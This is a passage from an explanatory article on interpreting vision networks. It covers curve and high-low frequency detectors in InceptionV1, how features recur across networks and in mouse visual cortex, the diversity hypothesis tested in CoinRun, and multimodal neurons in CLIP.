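Filling in the shapes or changing their colours barely changed the neurons' responses, but the neurons respond more strongly when the two sides of a curve have different colours. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah explained that line detectors respond to any change of colour across the line. This is why the feature visualizations of curves have garish colours.

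Curve detectors also respond partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, so they might detect any shape with the right orientation. The team tested this with angles. An angle excited a neuron when either of its two lines matched the direction of some part of the neuron's preferred curve, and excited it most when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The team then rounded the angles step by step into arcs, and the strongest response increased at every step. The neurons therefore respond to roundness as well as orientation, though straight edges and angles also excite them to some extent.

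#### Fragility

The plots of radius and orientation also contained thin streaks, where a barely visible change in a drawing shifted the response by several standard deviations. The team concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and found the same fragility in edge detectors as early as conv2d1.

These drawings varied in only two ways. A photograph can vary in every pixel, so the team expected worse cases there, including images deliberately altered to fool a neuron. "Detects curves" is therefore a good description of how 3b:379 behaves on most images, but it doesn't predict the response to every image. The team hoped researchers could study this fragility in early vision, where they can follow the whole circuit back to the pixels.

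#### Combing

Small lines at right angles to a curve, like the teeth of a comb, slightly increase a curve detector's response. The team called this combing and saw it in many networks, including some trained on images of places rather than ImageNet. There is weak evidence of it in animals too. When researchers used a method similar to feature visualization on a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the images that excited it most was a circular shape with lines pointing outward.

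The team had several possible explanations and no favourite:

- Many curves in the modern world have such lines, such as wheels with spokes and clock faces with marks around the rim.
- Combing may help later neurons to detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines may make a curve stand out more from its surroundings than a plain background does.
- It may be a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit, with no use of its own.

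The team built a prototype that used the curve detectors to trace curves in photographs, but combing made it draw unwanted perpendicular lines along them. The team thought it could remove these lines by editing the circuit, but didn't expect the prototype to match specialized curve-tracing programs.

#### Gaps and borderline cases

The ten neurons only roughly cover all orientations. Their tuning curves leave two large gaps on one side of the circle of orientations and smaller gaps on the opposite side. The team found that "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill these gaps. Sparse autoencoders later revealed more curve detectors, not visible in single neurons, for orientations in the gaps.

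Curve detectors appear in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a, but the description fits less well in mixed4a. Neuron 4a:406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Dataset examples showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle, so the team decided that it was better described as detecting a tilted circle in three dimensions. A researcher who tested it only with drawn curves might have called it an imperfect curve detector. The team acknowledged that choosing between such descriptions is partly subjective in mixed4a, where features shift from abstract shapes to objects.

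### From edges to curves

The team's account of how the network computes a curve covers five layers:

1. Gabor filters in conv2d0 detect small edges.
2. Neurons in conv2d1 combine these filters into more general edge detectors, the beginnings of line detectors.
3. Neurons in conv2d2 combine neighbouring edges into longer lines and tiny curves. Some respond to several nested curves at once, which the team believes helps later neurons to tolerate different radii.
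4. Lines and tiny curves excite the early curve detectors in mixed3a.
5. Early curves and lines excite the full curve detectors in mixed3b.

Each step from lines onward works the same way. A short piece of a large curve looks like a line or a flatter curve running along the tangent, the straight line that just touches the curve at that point. A neuron can therefore detect a large curve by responding to the right small piece at each position along it.

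Each early curve detector in mixed3a connects to a full curve detector in mixed3b through a five-by-five grid of weights. When the two have the same orientation, the grid contains an arc of strong positive weights surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative, so the early detector excites the later one wherever it fires along that arc. If their orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the early detector fits better. If their orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative, so the early detector inhibits the later one.

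This inhibition probably explains why the curve detectors in mixed3b lack a flaw found in those of conv2d2 and mixed3a. The earlier detectors also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, 180 degrees from their main orientation. The team called these responses echoes.

A simplified example shows how subtraction can remove an echo. Let L be an early detector for curves that bulge left and R one for curves that bulge right. Each outputs 10 for its own kind of curve and 3 for the opposite kind. A later neuron that detects left-bulging curves adds L and subtracts R:

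output = max(0, L − R)

| Image | L | R | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curve bulging left | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Curve bulging right | 3 | 10 | 0 |

The real neuron adds up input from many positions and also takes input from other families of neurons. Some of that input explains its tolerance of colour. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show that colour-contrast detectors of every hue excite a line detector when the colour changes across the line and inhibit it when the colour changes along the line. A line between red and green areas can therefore excite the detector even if both areas are equally bright.

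The output side of the circuit follows the same pattern. Curve detectors of different orientations, arranged around a centre, excite a circle detector in the next layer. If the curves face away from the centre, they instead excite a neuron the team named an evolute detector. In earlier layers, small curves similarly excite detectors for small circles.

### Ten copies of one circuit

The circuit for curves contains about 50,000 parameters, far too many for anyone to remember. The team could still describe it briefly because most of its parts are rotated copies of other parts. This is equivariance, which has a standard mathematical definition:

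f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is an image patch, f(x) is the list of responses from the ten curve detectors, and g is a rotation. The left-hand side is the list of responses to the rotated image. The right-hand side is the list of responses to the original image, reordered to match the rotation. If the detectors are exact copies at equal spacing, the two lists are the same. Ten detectors would be 36 degrees apart, so rotating the image by 36 degrees would move every response one place along the list.

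The weights between curve detectors have to rotate too. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early curve detectors and four later ones, each set spaced 90 degrees apart. Sixteen grids of 25 weights connect the two sets, for a total of 400 weights. If the symmetry is exact, grids with the same angle between their two detectors are rotated copies of each other. That angle can be 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so a reader needs to understand only four grids, or 100 weights.

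The saving grows with the number of orientations, and most of the families that lead up to the curve detectors are equivariant. Across the whole circuit, equivariance reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters. Olah and colleagues compare this to reverse engineering a program in which the compiler has copied the same function into many places, so an engineer who recognizes the function only needs to understand it once.

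The copies in InceptionV1 are not exact. Olah and colleagues chose those four detectors because they had clean weights and even spacing. The full family has gaps, and a five-by-five grid can't rotate exactly by 36 degrees. One neuron may also have slightly different connections or a small exception that the others lack. Someone who studies one detector and assumes the other nine match could miss this, so the 50-fold saving applies to understanding the main mechanism, not to checking every weight. Researchers also have to find the families first, which took the team a lot of work.

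Olah and colleagues tested their understanding by training a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. The network classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it developed curve detectors and several other rotating families like those in InceptionV1. The team counted this as a successful prediction and a useful check for researchers worried about fooling themselves. However, the team had already found curve detectors in every serious vision network it had examined closely, so finding them again was not very surprising. The prediction also covered only which features would form, not the details of the weights.

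### Writing the weights by hand

The most demanding test was to build curve detectors without training. Olah started with a network whose weights were all zero and wrote a small Python program to fill them in, using only the team's explanation of the algorithm. Cammarata then extended the work for publication. Olah reported at CVPR in June 2020 that the result, which the team called an "artificial artificial neural network", contained hundreds of neurons over five layers.

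Programmers call this a clean-room reimplementation, which means writing a new program from a description of the old one without copying its code. If the explanation had missed an important step, the new detectors would probably have failed. Copying InceptionV1's weights, by contrast, would have reproduced its behaviour even if nobody understood them.

The handwritten neurons worked reasonably well. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared them with the natural ones on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. Unlike the original, however, the handwritten version was not robust to changes in colour and texture. The team already knew part of the missing mechanism from studying how colour and texture detectors feed into shape detectors, but left much of it out of the handwritten version.

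The experiment shows that the team's algorithm is sufficient to detect drawn curves. It doesn't show that InceptionV1 does nothing else, because different weights can produce the same responses to a limited set of images. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm comes from reading its weights. The two results support each other, but both are strongest for large connections and simple images.

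In the 2021 interview, Olah said researchers can also replace the part of the original network they understand with a handwritten circuit. This is a harder test than using drawn curves, because any errors the handwritten circuit makes on photographs pass to the later layers.

#### The small weights

In listing the evidence from the weights, Olah and colleagues said they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights, though they saw no sign of a second cause of firing among them. But small weights can matter together. If 100 equally active input neurons each have a weight of 0.02, their combined effect is twice that of one such neuron with a weight of 1.

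Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies leaving connections out when researchers draw a circuit. They took 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including a version of Inception, and removed more and more of the connections leading to them. They didn't retrain the networks, so the remaining connections were those of the original network. They then measured how closely each neuron's responses to 2,000 photographs matched its original ones.

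Their results partly support the circuits team. One neuron in AlexNet had 12,864 grids of weights leading to it, directly or through earlier layers, and just 13 of them were enough to produce responses highly correlated with the originals. Other neurons lost their original behaviour much sooner as grids were removed.

Hamblin and colleagues also found that the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance. At the same level of pruning, they preserved a neuron's responses better by keeping the connections with the largest estimated effect on that neuron, calculated from gradients, than by keeping the largest weights. This is a problem for any explanation that starts from the largest weights, as the Circuits team's usually did. The curve circuit is supported by much more evidence than its large weights, but the same pruning test would show how much of each detector's response its main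 connections explain.

To rule out a rare exception, researchers would have to explain the small weights or prove a limit on how much those weights can together change the neuron's output.

### A week became months

The team initially estimated that understanding the curve family would take a week, but spent months on it. The researchers first worried that ten neurons were too narrow a topic for a paper, but by the end they thought a complete investigation would fill a book.

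The researchers recognized that spending months on ten neurons, about 0.1% of the network, might seem discouraging for a plan to explain all of it. They answered that the basics of a family are usually easy to see, and that they had understood what the curve detectors do at first glance. The months of work mostly confirmed that first impression, but also revealed the echoes, the fragility and the combing, which they had not seen at first. Some of the effort produced methods that also work on other neurons, such as drawn stimuli and edited circuits.

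A first glance may therefore be enough to label a neuron correctly, but the curve study doesn't show how often this is true. The team had picked an unusually favourable family, with a simple shape, a clear symmetry and only a few layers before it. The obvious description of 4a:406, a neuron one layer later, was wrong.

The team planned three articles on curve detectors. The first, on the neurons' behaviour, appeared in 2020, and the second, on their circuit, appeared in January 2021. The third, a comparison with other networks, never appeared in the Circuits series, and in 2023 Olah spoke of two papers on curve detectors.

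## High-low frequency detectors and whether features recur across networks

Curve detectors were a safe choice for a first detailed study because neuroscientists had already found them in animals, and it is easy to guess how a network could build them from edges. The team's methods might therefore work only on features that people already expect.

Fifteen neurons in mixed3a provided a harder test. The team unexpectedly found them while classifying early vision. Each responds to fine texture on one side of its receptive field and a smooth or blurry area on the other. The team named them high-low frequency detectors, after spatial frequency, which is how rapidly an image changes from place to place. A knitted jumper in sharp focus has high spatial frequencies, while a blurred wall has only low ones.

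Olah and colleagues said high-low frequency detectors confused them at first but seemed "simple and elegant" in retrospect, so an auditor can't count on knowing in advance what a network detects.

### What the detectors respond to

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) started with feature visualization. The optimized images for these neurons were all finely patterned on one side and smooth on the other. For neuron 3a:136, they also optimized for differences between images, and every image still showed the contrast in frequency.

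The photographs that excite 3a:136 most often show a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the metal mesh of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. Some of these show a change in texture but no boundary between objects, so Schubert and colleagues distinguish these neurons from boundary detectors.

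The researchers then drew artificial images with a finer pattern on one half than the other, varying the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full 360 degrees. A plain line looks the same after a 180-degree turn, but turning one of these images that far swaps its finer and coarser sides, so the network needs separate detectors for the two cases.

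This is good evidence, but there is less of it than for curve detectors. The photographs were only the ones that excited the neuron most, whereas the curve study sampled every level of response. Olah and colleagues said all seven of their arguments about curve detectors could be adapted to these neurons, but the article doesn't report a handwritten version of the circuit.

### Two groups of inputs

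A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. If earlier neurons already respond to oriented changes in texture, the detector could add up their responses along a line. Or it could combine neurons that have no particular orientation and get its own orientation from their spatial arrangement.

The weights mostly support the second explanation. Most of the strong inputs to neuron 3a:110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. These two groups of input neurons also feed the other high-low frequency detectors, in different spatial arrangements. One group appears to respond to fine textures in general and the other to smooth ones.

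Schubert and colleagues checked this grouping with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), a method that approximates a large table of numbers using a few simple patterns. Each row of the table is an input neuron, and each column is a position in a detector's grid of weights. NMF approximates each weight as a sum over factors k:

weight (neuron n, position p) ≈ Σ amount (n, k) × pattern (k, p)

Ordinary NMF requires both the amounts and the patterns to be zero or positive. Schubert and colleagues used a one-sided version that restricts only the amounts, because weights can inhibit as well as excite.

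In a made-up example with four input neurons and two positions, the pattern for the first factor is +2 on the left and −2 on the right, and the pattern for the second is −2 on the left and +2 on the right.

| Input neuron | Weight on left | Weight on right | Amount of factor 1 | Amount of factor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, fine stripes | +4 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| B, fine dots | +2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
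| C, smooth shading | −2 | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| D, blur | −6 | +6 | 0 | 3 |

If negative amounts were allowed, one factor would fit this table perfectly, with amounts of 2, 1, −1 and −3. Requiring non-negative amounts separates the texture neurons and the smooth neurons into two groups, which are easier to interpret. Any weights with this symmetry would split in the same way, so finding two opposite factors isn't very informative in itself. It is more informative that all the detectors share the same two groups and that each group has a recognizable meaning.

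To test that meaning, Schubert and colleagues ran feature visualization on each factor as a whole, which produced a generic fine pattern for one and a generic smooth pattern for the other. They then measured how the factors responded to drawn patterns of a single frequency at many rotations. The responses depended little on rotation. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, so they called them the HF-factor and the LF-factor.

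The detector combines the factors almost symmetrically. The HF-factor excites it on the side where texture belongs and inhibits it on the other side, and the LF-factor does the opposite. For a detector with texture on the left, a simplified version is:

output = max(0, HF left − HF right + LF right − LF left)

Suppose texture gives an HF response of 5 and a smooth area gives an LF response of 5. An image with texture on the left and a smooth area on the right produces an output of 10. The mirror image produces −10, which ReLU turns into zero. A patch that is entirely textured or entirely smooth also produces zero because the two sides cancel.

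#### What the factors leave out

Neuron 181 in conv2d2 doesn't fit this account neatly. It already detects a contrast between textures, so it has a spatial structure. If detector 3a:70 used that structure, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the weights look more like those of an ordinary high-frequency input, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. Schubert and colleagues suggest that neuron 181 may simply respond more strongly to high frequencies.

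The HF-factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, so calling it a detector of high frequencies is a slight simplification. This colour response may explain why the feature visualizations have these colours on their textured side.

The architecture may also make the factors look cleaner than they are. The connections from conv2d2 to mixed3a pass through a bottleneck, and multiplying the weights on either side of it gives a structure much like the one NMF imposes. Schubert and colleagues acknowledged this but found similar factors in other networks without such a bottleneck.

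### From texture to object boundaries

The next layer, mixed3b, uses these detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Backgrounds in photos are often out of focus, so a change from fine detail to blur suggests the edge of an object. Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Eight of the top 20 take part in some kind of boundary detection.

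Boundary detection is the most common use found for high-low frequency detectors. They also contribute to the other 12 neurons, which detect features such as bumps, lines, curves and textures.

Boundary detectors respond largely regardless of which side has the texture. Neuron 3b:345, whose response to fine texture does not appear in the expanded weights, takes strong positive input from high-low detectors facing either way across a vertical line. It combines this with evidence from edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Some high-low detectors instead inhibit neuron 3b:314, which detects double boundaries, where a boundary would break up a region that should be continuous.

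### The same detectors in other networks

In 2020, Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal and described what good evidence would look like. Researchers would first have to show that the same features form in many networks. Correlated responses would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would often fire on the same photographs without detecting the same thing. Researchers would then have to find matching features over several layers and show that the weights between them have the same structure.

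The high-low frequency detectors meet part of this standard. Schubert and colleagues found close counterparts in three other networks, all of them single neurons rather than combinations:

| Network | Layer | Approximate depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

Depth here means the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Each network has a family of these detectors that covers all orientations. Schubert and colleagues also found candidate detectors for three orientations in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places.

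"High-Low Frequency Detectors" then repeats the factorization on AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3. In all three, the weights split into a clear high-frequency factor and a clear low-frequency one on opposite sides. This is better evidence that the feature recurs than similar visualizations or correlated responses, because it suggests that the networks build the feature in the same way.

However, these are all convolutional networks trained to classify photographs, and the comparison covers one family of neurons and one step of its circuit. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Their result can't show what share of a network's features recur elsewhere.

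### A parallel in the mouse

Some neuroscientists told the circuits team that high-low frequency detectors might also exist in animals. Olah and colleagues wrote that if researchers used artificial networks to predict an unknown feature and biologists then found it, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. Overnight they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. They then used these models to generate 20 images for each neuron, as different from one another as possible, each predicted to evoke at least 85% of the response to the neuron's best image.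 The next day they showed the images to the same mice. This method is much like feature visualization with a diversity term, but it also tests the images on the real neuron.

On average, the generated images produced 75% of the response to the best image, compared with the model's target of 85%. For many neurons, the images had two parts. One part of the receptive field responded to almost any piece of a preferred texture, while the other required a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues tested this in the animals with new images built only from the texture and the fixed pattern, which produced 86% of the response to the original generated images. Images that used texture throughout produced only 31%.

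In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77% preferred higher frequencies in the texture part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the opposite. Ding and colleagues say this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

The search did not assume any particular feature in advance, so the resemblance is unlikely to come from wishful thinking. A mouse's brain also differs from InceptionV1 far more than AlexNet does. But the parallel is not exact, because the mouse neurons need a specific pattern on their low-frequency side, whereas InceptionV1's LF-factor responds to smooth areas in general. Ding and colleagues' evidence that these neurons prefer boundaries between different frequencies comes from the predictive models rather than direct tests in the animals. Nobody has shown that the mouse's brain builds the response from separate high- and low-frequency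 inputs.

### Counting the matches

Later researchers searched whole networks for matches instead of starting with a known feature. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, compared eight vision models, some that recognize images and some that generate them. They ran the same images through pairs of models and correlated each neuron's activity, position by position, with that of every neuron in the other model. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. They typically found about 50 shared concepts, including contours, colours and parts of objects.

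That is a small number for models with thousands of neurons each, although the count includes only concepts that appear in every model in a comparison. The evidence is also correlational, which Olah and colleagues considered inconclusive.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a stricter version of this method on vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The number of matched neurons followed a power law, where N is the total number of neurons, c is a constant and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7:

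matched neurons = c × N^α

With α at 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and didn't show this trend, so the method itself doesn't produce the result. But DINOv3, a recent vision model, didn't follow the pattern, possibly because its training puts extra constraints on the middle layers.

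The matched neurons were also easier to interpret. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. As models grew, GPT-5.4 answered yes more often for matched neurons and less often for the rest. A catalogue of shared neurons would therefore cover the neurons in a large network that are easiest to interpret and omit the majority, whose share grows with model size.

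Matching single neurons may miss features that networks spread over several neurons. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, avoided this problem by comparing which images each model represents similarly. For each of 162 vision models, they used a form of NMF to reduce the similarities among 22,248 photographs of objects to 50 dimensions, such as one that groups animals together. They then scored how well each dimension matched its counterparts in the other 161 models, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 a perfect match.

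Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even repeated analyses of the same model agreed only to about 0.84, so the highest score was roughly two thirds of the practical maximum. People found no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. Architecture, model size and accuracy didn't explain the differences between models. Mahner and colleagues conclude that models converge, but that the convergence is "far from complete".

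They found that the unshared dimensions contribute about as much to a model's similarity structure as the shared ones. This is their most important result for a complete explanation, because it means an auditor can't treat the unshared part of a network as noise. But most of this analysis concerns the layer just before a model's output, and early layers may have more in common.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the weights of networks trained on different sets of images, including the weights in early layers. They found that the main directions in the weights were similar over a range of layers. When they gave the training images random labels, the networks learned quite different weights, so the weights depend on the training task as well as the images. These weights still resembled those of other networks trained on random labels.

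*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined transformers, which divide an image into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. The researchers labelled about 6,600 features extracted with a second network and found simple features in early layers and objects in later ones, much as in convolutional networks. But one detector for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner lined up with the grid of patches. Listing it as a "corner detector" in a shared catalogue would be reasonable but would hide this failure, which is specific to the architecture.

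### Less varied training, less readable features

The universality claim also covers networks trained for different tasks, and there it has a clear counterexample. Olah noted in his 2020 talk that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues investigated why in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), using the game CoinRun.

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoiding enemies and saws, to reach a coin at the end. The researchers trained a small convolutional network by reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards rather than labelled examples. The network takes each 64 by 64 pixel image, chooses an action and estimates its chance of reaching the coin.

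When a game-playing network was trained on enough different levels, researchers found readable features in the third of its five convolutional layers, including detectors for coins, enemies and saws. They tested the saw detector by editing the weights so that later layers no longer used its output. The share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure barely changed. Making the saws invisible raised that share to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

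The interpretable features detected objects, and CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from level to level. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers mostly contained memorized combinations of colours. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that interpretable features tend to form if and only if the training data is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction.

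To test it, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers rated eight features in each network, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether a feature consistently responded to the same objects, and whether its effect on the network's estimate made sense. The table averages the results for the two networks and, for the features, the two researchers:

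| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so the less readable networks weren't simply bad at the game. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted, partly from irrelevant background objects, which works on familiar levels but fails on new ones.

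These results support the hypothesis, but the ratings are rough. The researchers sometimes disagreed widely, could partly guess the number of levels from the network's behaviour, and stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven". It is also complicated by one of their experiments, in which they added randomly generated artwork to CoinRun but feature visualization still produced only clouds of colour. They suspected that the network could still succeed using simple visual shortcuts, so variety may help only if it matters for the task.

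Mahner and colleagues' data fits the same pattern. Networks trained on a single visual task, such as removing noise from an image, had average scores of 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the kind of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models. In a separate comparison of four models that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. These scores measure how much a network shares with others, not how readable it is, but networks that shared more tended to be more readable.

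The diversity hypothesis casts doubt on the hope that narrow systems will be the easiest to understand. InceptionV1 has a narrow task but learned it from 1.2 million varied photographs. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained on near-identical images from a single factory camera could be harder to understand than InceptionV1, even though its task is simpler.

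## Multimodal neurons in CLIP, 2021

OpenAI trained CLIP on far more varied images than ImageNet contains, so if the diversity hypothesis is right, CLIP should have many readable features. In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons in CLIP respond to a person, a country or an emotion, whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. They called these neurons multimodal.

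### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and image and text embeddings have the same length so that they can be compared. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both networks from scratch on 400 million captioned images from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for captions containing any of 500,000 terms and kept up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each.

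They first tried to predict the exact words of each caption. This was inefficient, because people can write many different captions for the same photograph. Their final method only has to work out which caption belongs to which image. The networks process a batch of N images and N captions, then compute the cosine similarity of all N × N combinations, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the others. For image i and caption j, the calculation is:

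probability (j given i) = exp(s × similarity (i, j)) / Σ exp(s × similarity (i, k))

The sum runs over every caption k in the batch, and s is a learned scale. The loss for each image is the negative log probability of its real caption. CLIP runs the same calculation from captions to images and averages the two losses.

Here is a made-up batch of three pairs, with the similarities already multiplied by s:

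| Image | "My dog at the beach" | "Spider-Man returns" | "Fog over San Francisco" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog on sand | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Comic cover | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| City skyline | 2 | 1 | 4 |

For the dog photograph, the real caption gets a probability of about 87% and the San Francisco caption gets about 12%. Training then adjusts the weights to widen that gap.

CLIP's training batches contained 32,768 pairs, so every image had 32,767 wrong captions, and some of these would have been close to right. CLIP could more easily pick the right caption for a photo of a man at a microphone if it could identify him and had learned what people say about him. InceptionV1 didn't need to do either to predict its 1,000 labels. Goh and colleagues add that networks trained on text usually learn features for abstract topics. For the two sides of CLIP to match, either the text side has to lose those features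 or the image side has to develop its own versions.

The captions also help explain why CLIP can read. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points to captions that repeat words visible in the image.

CLIP can sort images into new categories without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A user puts each label into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and CLIP selects the sentence whose embedding best matches the image. The best model in Radford and colleagues' paper classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. The wording affects accuracy, partly because some labels are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine. Using the sentence instead of the bare label raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage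 points, and combining 80 different sentences added another 3.5.

Goh and colleagues focused on a medium-sized model, RN50x4, which uses about four times as much computation as ResNet-50. Its image encoder is mostly a convolutional network, so the team could reuse the methods it had developed for InceptionV1.

### The Spider-Man neuron and its human counterparts

Neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of RN50x4 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, real spiders and the written word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. Goh and colleagues compared it with a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

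The team was struck by how much CLIP's neurons resembled some in the human brain. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described neurons that fired for particular people, which they had recorded through electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients. According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, the most famous one fired for seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Such neurons also fired for written and spoken names. According to *An extension of the localist representation theory*, another neuron responded to Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman.

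Both kinds of neuron also respond to things related to their main subject. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron fired for a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Goh and colleagues didn't find an Aniston neuron in CLIP, but they found a *Friends* neuron that fires for Aniston.

Similar responses don't show that brains and CLIP produce them in the same way. There is also much less human evidence, since experimenters could show a patient only a limited number of pictures, whereas Goh and colleagues could search millions. The two kinds of neuron may also have different functions. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes the human cells as building blocks for memories of past experiences, which CLIP doesn't have. Goh and colleagues avoided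 the name "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to read too much into the artificial ones, and preferred to think of them as visual versions of the topic features in language models.

### Labelling the Trump neuron

Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model it examined. Cammarata studied one of these neurons by labelling about 650 images blind, as he had done for curve detector 3b:379. Finding enough images for the most extreme bands of activation required searching through millions. Of the labelled images that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and political symbols. Images of associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly.

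The neuron responded most negatively to images of subjects such as rap musicians, video games, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned Black or gay rights, so the team took the top ten image search results for each of those two subjects, without looking at the activations first. These images also reliably inhibited the neuron, typically by 3 to 6 standard deviations.

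The method measures what share of the images that strongly excite the neuron concern Trump. It can't measure what share of Trump images excite the neuron, because those that don't are lost among the huge number of images with activations near zero. The team partly addressed this by searching for photographs of named people giving speeches and comparing the neuron's responses.

A second study, of over 400 images, covers one of RN50x4's three Africa neurons. The neuron responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium responses, which are much more common, are mostly to people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would have missed most of what this neuron does.

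The researchers called it the East Africa neuron, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", the name of a West African country. They suspected that the three neurons differed in interesting ways but said they lacked the cultural knowledge to tell. Checking labels like these takes expertise that an interpretability team may not have, whereas anybody can check whether a picture contains a curve.

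### How many neurons were readable

To estimate how much of the final convolutional layer people could interpret, the team classified a sample of 50 neurons:

| Judgement | Neurons | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable | 38 | 76% |
| Polysemantic, with interpretable parts | 9 | 18% |
| Not yet explained | 3 | 6% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 64% to 88%. It covers the uncertainty from sampling 50 neurons, but not the chance that the researchers misjudged some of them. The figure is only weak support for the diversity hypothesis because nobody made the same estimate for InceptionV1's last layer. The 2020 estimate that the team understood about 30% of InceptionV1 covered the whole network, and some of those neurons had received much more study.

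"Interpretable" also has a looser meaning here than it did for curves. Spiders and a masked superhero don't look alike and are linked only by a name. The team found other neurons whose meanings seem to be linked by spelling, including one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. It counted these as polysemantic but couldn't rule out coincidence. A person has to decide where one topic ends and another begins, with no agreed rule for doing so.

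Neurons with several kinds of trigger also cause problems for feature visualization, which tends to mix them together or show just one. Goh and colleagues developed a version that steers the picture towards a chosen theme, such as faces or architecture. They first trained a simple classifier to recognize the theme from activity in an earlier layer, then searched for the image x that maximizes:

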